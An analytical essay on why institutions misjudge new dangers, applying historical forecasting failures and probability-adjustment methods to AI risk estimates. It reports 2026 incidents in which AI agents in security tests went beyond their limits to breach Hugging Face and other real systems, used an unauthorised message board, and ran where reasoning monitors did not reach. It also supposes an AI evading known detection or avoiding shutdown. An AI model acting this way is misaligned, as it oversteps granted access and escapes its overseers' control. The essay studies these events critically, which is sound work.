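OpenAI's framework focused on what customers might do with a released model. A High rating required safeguards before deployment, but only a Critical rating required them during development regardless of release plans. The Hugging Face attack happened during development. OpenAI monitored agents' reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in the security tests where the attack took place. The company found afterwards that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

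ExploitGym had no danger threshold. OpenAI listed it as "informational", a way of comparing models, and recorded how often each model succeeded. The score did not show whether an agent had tried to attack someone else's computers during the test.

Some tests did look for misconduct, but mostly for sabotage and scheming. AISI checked whether Sol would secretly sabotage AI safety research and found no confirmed case of it doing so without being led into it. Apollo Research, an evaluation company, found no evidence that the risk of catastrophic scheming was substantially higher than with earlier models. Both findings may be right, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly trying to pass a test and went far beyond its limits to do so.

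This resembles what Eden called an organisational frame in American nuclear planning, where focusing on the danger being measured led planners to neglect another they knew about. OpenAI's staff had seen the message board, and its system card described the excessive persistence, but neither was part of the measurement that decided whether a model was Critical. The parallel is imperfect because OpenAI's omission did not last for decades. By mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023. The company now monitors the reasoning of every model at least as capable as Sol when training or testing it with access to tools.

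Thresholds are useful because outsiders can hold a company to them. The critics who spoke to Fortune needed a written definition of Critical to compare the attack with. The 2023 framework also described AI systems that could carry out novel attacks without human direction. OpenAI foresaw this type of danger years ahead, but did not expect it to appear in its own tests in the summer of 2026.

### Reasons to play the danger down

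A company that rates its model as very dangerous has to spend more on safeguards and may have to delay the model's release while competitors go ahead. For example, OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, its next model. It paused two weeks of training and kept its largest planned training run on hold. New monitoring for its most capable training runs needs about 20% more computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

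OpenAI's willingness to bear these costs suggests that commercial pressure doesn't always keep ratings low. But it made the announcement less than three weeks after admitting responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, when a low rating would have been hard to defend. Nobody knows whether it would have been as cautious without the attack.

Anthropic had a strong financial reason to reassure people in the autumn of 2026. On 19 November it sold about $81 billion of shares to the public, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, and investors might pay less for a company whose products could cause a disaster. But a company selling shares has a reason to disclose every serious risk, because shareholders can sue if it hides one. Going public can therefore lead a company to list many possible dangers but avoid saying how likely they are.

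Fear of lawsuits may also discourage AI companies from making numerical forecasts at all, which would make their judgment impossible to score. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI*. If OpenAI had written in June that such an attack had a 20% chance of happening, the state's lawyers could quote that forecast in court.

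These pressures may have shaped Anthropic's first account of its own incidents. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests by an outside firm. The news site Forkast reports that the company described this as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning the fault lay more with the test arrangements than with the model's behaviour. A month later, Anthropic blamed both the arrangements and the model's behaviour. The first description was more favourable to its product, but it had some basis in fact. Anthropic explained that someone had connected the test to the internet by mistake, although the model's instructions described a simulation without internet access. It also used a second model to review 9.2 million suspicious transcripts for similar cases and found none as serious. Anthropic may have changed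 its view simply because it had investigated for longer.

### Reasons to play it up

AI companies can also gain from alarming forecasts. Calling a model too dangerous to release advertises its power, and warning of danger gets a company a hearing from the officials who write the rules.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing for the leading AI companies and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

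The charge has some force, since a company worth over a trillion dollars can afford compliance costs that a small rival can't. A waiting period could also help the leading companies by slowing them all at once, so that none has to fear losing its place. But the delay would apply to the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, while those further behind caught up. Amodei's motives don't affect whether AI is dangerous, though they are a reason to check Anthropic's evidence more carefully. The July incidents are better evidence than a speech because independent investigators examined some of the records.

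Staff beliefs may also lead to high estimates. Anthropic published two surveys in October 2026 under the title *The AI expectations gap*. Of the employees who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. Self-selection could explain much of the gap in expectations, just as it probably raised the risk estimates of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament. Employees may also know more about models still in development.

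A Nobel-level discovery is a benefit, so the surveys do not show that Anthropic's staff overestimate danger. People who expect rapid progress can also be optimistic about its effects, as most superforecasters were in 2026.

Public officials also have incentives to overstate or understate the danger. Representative Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, argued that the findings AISI disclosed made passing the bill much more urgent. A legislator promoting a bill has a reason to stress the danger, while a government that wants its country's AI industry to grow has a reason to minimise it. AISI may have a reason to exaggerate, because it depends on ministers believing that advanced models need testing. Its August report on the incident is more believable because it admitted a failure in AISI's own precautions.

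The July incidents do not show which incentives are stronger. OpenAI published METR's and AISI's unfavourable findings in its system card, and Anthropic had written about its models' weaknesses before they caused trouble, so neither company was concealing the general problem. The clearest omissions, such as the lack of a published assessment for an unreleased model, are easier to explain by rules that covered only releases. But a company that saves money under such rules has little reason to change them, so the rules and the incentives may have reinforced each other.

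### Assessors inside the companies

Outsiders need to see internal records to judge whether a company's published estimate matches what its staff believe. The METR and Redwood investigation was a limited attempt to examine such records. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and could read the agents' unedited reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts, according to beSpacific's repost of their report (2026). They took no payment, and apart from exceptions they noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

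Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation. The inquiry therefore left out the two events that reveal most about what OpenAI's staff expected, the May sighting and the decision of 27 June, and the public knows about both only from OpenAI.

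In the autumn, both companies agreed to longer arrangements. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI described its agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

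These assessors may be able to collect a private and a public estimate from the same organisation at the same time, which most of the historical cases lack. They could also ask staff to write down probabilities before a test begins. Whether readers see these numbers will depend on what the companies treat as confidential. The agreed scope of an assessment can also leave out the most revealing events, as it did in August.

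## Whether the lessons carry over to AI and how to adjust a forecast

The table compares the main cases. The fourth column shows whether people underestimated or overestimated the danger, and the last column covers those who disagreed at the time.

| Case | Forecast or assumption | Outcome | Error about the danger | Experience available | Doctrine | Incentives | Were dissenters right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
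| Prussian War Ministry, before 1914 | Early defeats would soon end a war | Over four years of fighting | Too low | Quick victory in 1870; observers in Manchuria | Belief that modern economies could not bear a long war | No clear evidence | Yes, on length (Moltke) |
| British army tactics, before 1914 | Established methods would still work | Heavy losses | Too low | Boer War; observers in Manchuria | Strong influence | No clear evidence | Yes, on dispersal and indirect fire |
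| British air-raid planners, 1937 | 600,000 dead in sixty days | About 60,000 dead in the whole war | Too high | A few raids in 1917–18 | Theory of the knock-out blow | RAF's independence and budget | Some, on panic; others were also too high |
| American nuclear planners, 1950s–1990s | Damage from blast alone | No nuclear war to check against | Too low, by a disputed amount | Tokyo and Hiroshima | Strong influence | Possibly a larger arsenal | Probably |
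| Castle Bravo, 1954 | Between 4 and 8 megatons (sources differ) | 15 megatons | Too low | One earlier test of this size | Little influence | Tight budgets discouraged evacuation | Yes, those who allowed for 15 or more |
| Western analysts on Ukraine, 2022 | Kyiv could fall within days | Russia never took it | Too high for a quick conquest, too low for a long war | Crimea and Syria | Counting equipment | Defence funding; a few leading figures | Mostly |
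| Russian government, 2022 | Little resistance | 1.4 million Russian casualties by 2026 | Too low | Crimea | Commanders ignored their own | Officers feared giving bad news | Unknown |
| US officials on Hormuz, 2026 | Iran would not close the strait for long | Tanker traffic down 90% after six months | Too low | Iranian restraint in 2011 and 2025 | Focus on mines | Leaders preferred hopeful advice | Yes on the closure, partly wrong on the method |
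| NASA managers, 1986 | One loss in 100,000 flights | Two in 135 | Too low | 24 successful flights | Judgment preferred to failure statistics | Funding and schedule | Yes |
| Forecasters of AI progress, 2022–26 | Slow gains | Much faster gains | Progress too low; danger untested | Older trends | Habit of expecting little change | Little sign | Mostly, though company leaders were slightly too fast |
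| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Serious misbehaviour would stay rare | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Probably too low | Years of research on cheating; message boards seen since May | Thresholds built around release | High ratings are costly | Partly (outside testers) |

Eight of these eleven errors made a danger look too small. The count is poor evidence about institutions in general, because historians and investigators chose most of the cases after something had gone wrong.

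Almost all of the forecasters had some relevant experience, but it came from different conditions or from too few events to be reliable. In most cases, someone else had better information, often within the same organisation.

Whether people overestimate or underestimate a danger seems to depend on where it comes from. People usually underestimate dangers created by their own plans or machines, as NASA's managers, the Russian government and the designers of Castle Bravo did. They overestimated what an enemy could do in the cases of German bombers, Iraq's weapons in 2002 and the Russian army in 2022. But American intelligence expected the first Soviet atomic test later than it happened, and a NATO college underrated Russia shortly before the seizure of Crimea. A search through so few cases will probably turn up some pattern, so this one needs testing on others. It does have a plausible cause,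 because planners may lose a project by admitting it is dangerous and may lose a war by underrating an enemy.

### Testing the argument about AI

The argument from history to AI is that institutions misjudge new dangers, that they mostly underestimate them, that inexperience, doctrine and incentives explain these errors, and that the same causes distort judgments of AI. The historical cases support the claim that institutions misjudge new dangers, but they support the claim of underestimation mainly for dangers that an institution creates itself.

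A company assessing its own AI model is in NASA's position, so its estimate of the risk is more likely to be too low. A defence ministry assessing a rival country's AI is more like the British officials who counted German bombers, so its estimate may well be too high. Academics and superforecasters are in neither position, so the historical cases are little help in predicting whether their estimates will be too high or too low.

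Inexperience certainly applies to AI, since nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe. Artificial general intelligence hasn't arrived, so no forecast of its date has come true yet. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, cites a study of 95 predictions about when AI would reach human level. The experts' dates looked no different from non-experts' dates or from earlier predictions that had already failed. This is a good reason to distrust the dates, but the failed predictions had expected AI too soon, so they are not evidence that forecasters usually expect it too late.

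AI forecasters also rely on tools built for other questions. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (Sempere, 2023) describes excellent forecasters as an imperfect fit for long-term questions. Benchmarks measure skill rather than harm, and their faults can make AI look more capable than it is. When researchers hid one answer option in questions from the MMLU test, GPT-4 guessed the missing option 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the test in training. A benchmark can also distract people from a danger it doesn't measure, as ExploitGym did.

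Many of the forecasters have conflicts of interest, and the companies control much of the evidence. According to the RAND review, OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed did not learn this until the day OpenAI announced a new model's score. The companies also hold the best data on how much AI speeds up AI research, and their researchers have reasons to stress its contribution. These interests would lead outsiders to overestimate progress, but companies also have reason to avoid high danger ratings, so incentives don't bias all judgments of AI in the same direction.

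AI also differs in an important way from the historical cases, most of which were wars. In a war, the enemy looks for a response that planners have not prepared for. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz with drones and missiles when American planners were thinking about mines. A technology has no such purpose, although criminals who use it do. Carpenter and colleagues add that a misaligned AI system, one with goals its developers did not intend, might avoid the harmful actions people had prepared for and choose others. If that is right, the difference between AI and war will shrink as AI systems become more capable.

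Feedback is much more frequent in AI. A general might fight one great war in a career, while an AI developer sees new test results every few weeks and can study small incidents before a large one happens. This feedback should reduce errors in forecasting what AI can do, but it helps much less with estimating the chance of catastrophe. Frequent tests without a disaster can even be falsely reassuring, as successful space shuttle flights were.

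Thousands of researchers also argue about AI risk in public, whereas Burke and Kistiakowsky objected to the nuclear war plan in secret. This makes an institution less likely to overlook a danger for lack of warning. But the public can't correct problems it doesn't know about. OpenAI's staff had seen agents using an unauthorised message board about two months before outsiders heard of the attack on Hugging Face.

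The forecast of air-raid deaths was too high, which counts against raising every estimate of AI risk. Like AI, the bomber was a new technology that was improving quickly. People knew its worst effects mainly from descriptions, and experts outside the government agreed that it was terrible.

Forecasts can also change what happens. Gordon Moore's observation that computer chips were steadily improving became a target that the industry planned around, and Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Forecasts of rapid AI progress may attract money and talent that speed it up, while a convincing warning of disaster may lead people to prevent it.

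History therefore gives reason to doubt all estimates of AI risk and to be especially suspicious of developers' reassurances about their own systems, but it does not follow that everyone should raise their estimates.

### Allowing for faulty reasoning

Doubt about an estimate can still change the number. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from the fact that a calculated risk is correct only if the reasoning behind it is sound. The full probability has to include the case where it isn't:

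P(event) = P(event | reasoning sound) × P(reasoning sound) + P(event | reasoning unsound) × P(reasoning unsound)

Suppose a report puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.4%, close to the superforecasters' median for human extinction by 2100. A reader thinks there is a 5% chance that the report's reasoning is unsound, and that the risk would be 10% in that case. The reader's estimate is then 0.4% × 0.95 + 10% × 0.05, or 0.38% + 0.5%, which comes to about 0.9%, more than double the report's figure.

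| Published estimate | Chance that the reasoning is unsound | Risk if it is unsound | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 5% | 10% | 0.88% |
| 0.4% | 1% | 10% | 0.50% |
| 0.4% | 20% | 10% | 2.32% |
| 0.4% | 5% | 1% | 0.43% |
| 0.4% | 5% | 0.1% | 0.385% |
| 0.0001% | 5% | 10% | 0.50% |
| 12% | 5% | 10% | 11.9% |

The size of the adjustment is the chance that the reasoning is unsound multiplied by the difference between the risk in that case and the published estimate. In the first row, that is 5% of 9.6 percentage points, or 0.48 points. The adjustment is downward when the risk under unsound reasoning is below the published estimate, as in the fifth and last rows.

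Doubt changes very low estimates most. The same doubts make a risk of one in a million 5,000 times as large but barely change a risk of 12%. Ord and colleagues accept that doubt also lowers very high estimates for the same reason, so someone who is 99% sure of an AI catastrophe should apply the formula too.

Ord and colleagues estimate the chance that an argument is unsound by looking separately at its theory, model and calculations. Lord Kelvin's theory failed when he estimated the age of the Earth without knowing about radioactivity. The designers of Castle Bravo understood the physics but used a model that left out an important reaction. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation error because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. If an argument has a 99% chance of an adequate theory, a 97% chance of an adequate model given that theory, and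 a 99% chance of correct calculations, the chance that all three hold is 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.99, or about 95%. The chance that the argument is unsound is therefore about 5%.

Published error rates from medicine give a rough idea of how often to expect mistakes. One analysis estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, although lives depend on them. Papers about AI catastrophe rest on much less settled theory than medicine does, so a 5% chance of error is probably too low an estimate for most of them.

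The risk when the reasoning is unsound is harder to estimate, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. A safety study for a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York put the chance that it would destroy the Earth below two in a billion per year of operation. The argument had about thirty steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, over a million times the risk the study had calculated. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The study had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but anyone alive to do the study would observe that the Earth had survived, however lucky they had been. After correcting the flaw, Tegmark and Bostrom calculated an even lower limit on the risk, less than one in a trillion per year.

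*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to courts. Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who had studied the safety of a later collider, spoke of probabilities below one in 10⁴⁰. A judge could accept his physics and still reject that number as the real risk, because the chance of a mistake in the argument must be far greater.

The formula works less well for AI forecasts than for estimates of collider risk. A physicist's estimate comes from an explicit argument, whereas a superforecaster's 0.4% is a personal judgment that may already allow for the chance that the forecaster is wrong. Applying the formula to it could count the same doubt twice, so a reader should first ask the forecaster whether the figure includes that doubt.

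For judgments, treating the formula as a weighted average of rival views may be more useful. Suppose a reader trusts the superforecasters' reasoning with 95% confidence and would otherwise accept the 3% that the AI experts gave for extinction. The adjusted estimate is 0.53%, or 1.7% if the reader has equal confidence in both groups. An advantage of this method is that the reader must say whose view would replace the rejected one. But if both groups share a mistake, averaging their estimates won't remove it.

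A second argument can reduce the doubt if it is independent of the first. If two independent arguments each support the figure of 0.4% and each has a 5% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is 0.25%. If the risk in that case is 10%, the adjusted estimate is 0.42%, compared with 0.88% for one argument. Agreement among forecasters who have read the same papers and talked to one another for years reduces the doubt much less.

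### Why a correction cannot simply be borrowed

Friedman's survey of national security officials measured their errors, but it doesn't show how to correct an AI risk estimate of 0.4%. Of the statements that officials rated 10% likely to be true, 32% were true. Multiplying the AI estimate by 3.2 gives 1.3%, adjusting its odds by the same factor as in the survey gives 1.7%, and adding 22 percentage points gives 22.4%. The survey gives no reason to prefer one of these results, because it tested nothing like a 0.4% risk.

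The survey's results also imply two different corrections for the same forecast. An official who gives a catastrophe a 10% chance also gives its absence a 90% chance. Using the survey to correct the 10% raises the chance of catastrophe to 32%. But only 57% of the statements that officials rated at 90% were true, so correcting the 90% raises the chance of catastrophe to 43%. The two answers differ because the results depended on the mix of statements in the survey. The Canadian intelligence analysts' probabilities were too close to 50%, so they would need the opposite correction.

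Taking a correction factor from a single historical case is worse. Fighting on the Western Front in the First World War lasted 39 times as long as Schlieffen had allowed for beating France, and multiplying the 0.4% estimate by 39 gives 15.6%. British officials expected six times as many air-raid casualties as occurred, so correcting for their error would lower the estimate to 0.07%. NASA's managers underestimated the chance of an accident by a factor of about 1,500, which would raise the estimate to 600%. These errors concern different quantities, so the size of one doesn't indicate the likely size of another.

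Correcting a forecast for past errors is defensible when the same forecasters made those errors on similar questions. Todd's improved forecasts of AI benchmarks met this condition because they used earlier mistakes about other benchmarks. Nobody has such a record for AI catastrophes. Until someone does, publishing a range, with the assumptions behind each end, is better than multiplying an estimate by a factor from history.

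### Scenario writers and underwriters

Insurers already estimate losses from events that have never happened. The US government's terrorism insurance programme sends them detailed descriptions of imaginary attacks. One describes a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, and gives the bomb's size and the wind direction. Insurers must estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers.

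Carpenter and colleagues want to extend this method to AI. An agency would write a detailed scenario, and a separate group of underwriters would estimate its probability and cost. The agency would publish the results and then write another scenario. The terrorism exercise focuses mainly on losses, so the AI version would add the harder task of estimating how often such an event might happen.

The benefit comes from including disasters that an estimate based only on past events would omit. Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year and would cost $50 billion, for an expected cost of $1 billion a year. An analyst who studies only past events and has a 30% chance of thinking of this disaster will, on average, leave out $700 million a year. American nuclear planners made a similar omission when they counted damage from blast but not from fire.

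This calculation assumes that the underwriters' errors cancel out on average. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that if the underwriters are as frightened as the writers, someone who ignores the scenario may reach a better estimate. They therefore keep the two groups separate, so that a writer can imagine something terrible and an underwriter can still give it a probability near zero. Britain had no such separation before 1939, because the Air Staff supplied both the scenario of a knock-out blow and the estimate of casualties per ton of bombs. An independent underwriter with the later figures from Barcelona might have cut that estimate by two-thirds.

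The method has other weaknesses. Two overlapping scenarios can count the same disaster twice, so a long list may exaggerate the total risk. The model treats disasters as independent, although one successful attack can encourage others or damage systems that many industries need. A published scenario could help an attacker, and might show a misaligned AI system which actions its overseers are ready to detect. The underwriters will seldom learn whether their estimates were right. Nobody has shown that the method improves forecasts of AI risk, but it takes little effort to try on smaller disasters, which happen often enough to check the estimates.

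### Forecasts tied to decisions

Officials make little use of forecasts partly because they can't tell what to do from a probability alone. The RAND review, most of which language models drafted under the direction of human researchers, recommends asking conditional questions instead. A government might ask how likely a serious AI-assisted cyberattack is within two years, with and without a requirement for outside testing. If the answers are 4% with testing and 6% without it, the government can compare the cost of testing with the benefit of cutting the risk by two percentage points, though the answers may be wrong.

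The review also advises governments to decide in advance which events should make them reconsider. Its examples include AI completing weeks-long software projects on its own and AI automating more than half of AI research. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find such events. They interviewed 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters and produced 75 questions whose answers would be informative about AI risk.

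Asking forecasters how they would react to such an event also exposes inconsistent beliefs. Someone who gives AI catastrophe a 0.4% chance, and would raise this to 5% after seeing an AI copy itself and avoid shutdown, can give that event at most an 8% chance, because 5% of 8% is already 0.4%. A forecaster who thinks the event has a 30% chance needs to change one of the other two numbers. Writing the numbers down beforehand also makes it harder to explain the event away if it happens.

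RAND's reviewers are wary of triggers that automatically change policy. AI has already passed many milestones that once seemed remarkable without a sudden change in policy, and people often disagree about what a milestone means. Milestones also go out of date quickly. In April 2026 the review placed leading models well below expert level on FrontierMath, and by September one had scored 94%.

That caution is reasonable for national policy but less so for a laboratory running a dangerous test. On 27 June OpenAI's responders knew that agents were communicating without permission, and staff let the test continue. If a rule had required them to stop the test until someone explained the communication, the delay would have been a few days at most. An unnecessary pause does little harm, so it makes sense to pause automatically and then use judgment to decide what to do next.

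When to act should also depend on the policy. The RAND review recommends basing security measures on what a model has shown it can do, even before its release, because a dangerous ability matters as soon as it exists. Help for displaced workers can wait until there are signs of displacement, but governments need years to set up the programmes.

The reviewers prefer measures that would help whether powerful AI comes in 2030 or 2050, such as hiring technical experts and testing models independently. They reject the argument that governments should always prepare for the earliest plausible date because being unready would be worse than overpreparing. Overpreparing does harm that is harder to see, such as rules that only large companies can afford to follow, or useful research that never happens. The reviewers' preference is sound, but it offers little help in deciding on expensive measures that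 make sense only if the danger is near.

### Protecting dissent

The table makes dissenters look very reliable, partly because historians rarely write about those who wrongly predicted a disaster. J. B. S. Haldane criticised the British government's air-raid precautions, but he overestimated casualties by about as much as the Air Staff did. Institutions should check dissenting views, but they will sometimes be right to reject them.

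*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) uses the Challenger disaster to argue that the worse a possible harm is, the less likely it needs to be before a warning deserves attention. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the shuttle's boosters, and several colleagues had warned NASA of the danger before the launch. The paper considers the objection that these engineers had objective evidence, which people who warn about AI lack. It replies that the engineers had no large statistical trials either, and that people managing risks often have to work with imprecise expert judgments. This reply understates the evidence available in 1986, which included failure rates for similar rockets, a kind of record that warnings about AI catastrophe don't have.

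Another objection is that if tiny probabilities count, anyone can stop a project by describing a large enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that the probabilities people give for AI disaster are far from tiny, but not all of them are. The median AI researcher gave extremely bad outcomes a 5% chance, while superforecasters gave extinction by 2030 a one-in-a-million chance. Ord and colleagues have a better answer, which is that if an action, such as dropping a pencil, has no plausible way of causing a disaster, avoiding it seems just as likely to cause one, so the two risks cancel out. Anyone who gives a warning should therefore have to explain how the harm would happen.

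Dissenters need more than protection from punishment. Burke and Kistiakowsky were too senior to ignore, but the nuclear war plan still left out fire. Paul Van Riper's critique of the 2002 war game received no reply. A better procedure would require dissenters to give a probability and a deadline, and someone outside their chain of command to answer in writing. The organisation could later score both sides.

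This procedure could pay for itself even if most warnings were wrong. Suppose an AI company investigates forty written warnings a year at $100,000 each and only two turn out to be right. The investigations cost $4 million, so they are worthwhile if each correct warning prevents more than $2 million in losses.

Ord and colleagues suggest building disagreement into the assessment. A "blue" team tries to estimate a risk objectively, a "red" team tries to show that the danger is real, and the two take turns criticising each other's work. As Van Riper's experience shows, this works only if the people running the exercise can't change the rules when the red team wins.

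Some useful precautions don't require a probability estimate. In an introduction to risk research, Cooke describes two approaches to studying accidents. Normal accident theory holds that serious accidents will eventually happen in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little time to intervene. Researchers of high-reliability organisations study how some groups, such as aircraft carrier crews, do dangerous work with few accidents. NASA's software team worked much like one of these organisations. An AI developer could do the same without first settling whether the risk of catastrophe is 0.4% or 12%.

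### AI forecasters

AI systems can now forecast ordinary events about as well as the best people. In the Forecasting Research Institute's July results, a system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms, which often require judgment about one-off events. The institute cautions that its human forecasts date from 2024, so comparing them with current AI becomes less reliable over time.

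Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters in that comparison worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although they normally do better in teams. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a reason to find fault. A newer comparison avoids most of these problems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

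These results do not show that AI can forecast an unprecedented catastrophe. Good Judgment points out that the questions were unlike the novel problems with little data that its clients bring. It adds that when researchers showed an earlier model, GPT-4.5, the prices on prediction markets, its forecasts correlated almost perfectly with those prices (0.994). Copying a market can work well for forecasting an election or an interest rate, but no reliable market exists for human extinction.

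AI forecasters have also tended to underestimate AI, as human forecasters do. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), the best human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. OpenAI published a solution in September. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year before Alexander wrote, they also did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Specialists expect that weakness to fade gradually, but conditional questions are the ones policymakers most need answered.

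Researchers at the institute can partly test forecasts of cause and effect using Freeciv, a computer game about building a civilisation. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens, so they can compare a forecast with the whole range of possible results, which is impossible in the real world. But the game has fixed rules, and its designers have already decided which disasters can happen.

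AI forecasters can help estimate the risk of catastrophes even before anyone has fully tested the forecasters. They can answer hundreds of wordings of the same question for little money and check whether their probabilities of a disaster happening and not happening add up to 100%, which people's estimates often don't. After human underwriters have judged a small sample of scenarios, AI systems could also estimate the probabilities of thousands, and the two sets of estimates could be compared. If the question is how dangerous a company's model is, the forecasters should include AI systems from other companies, because systems from the same developer may have the same blind spots.
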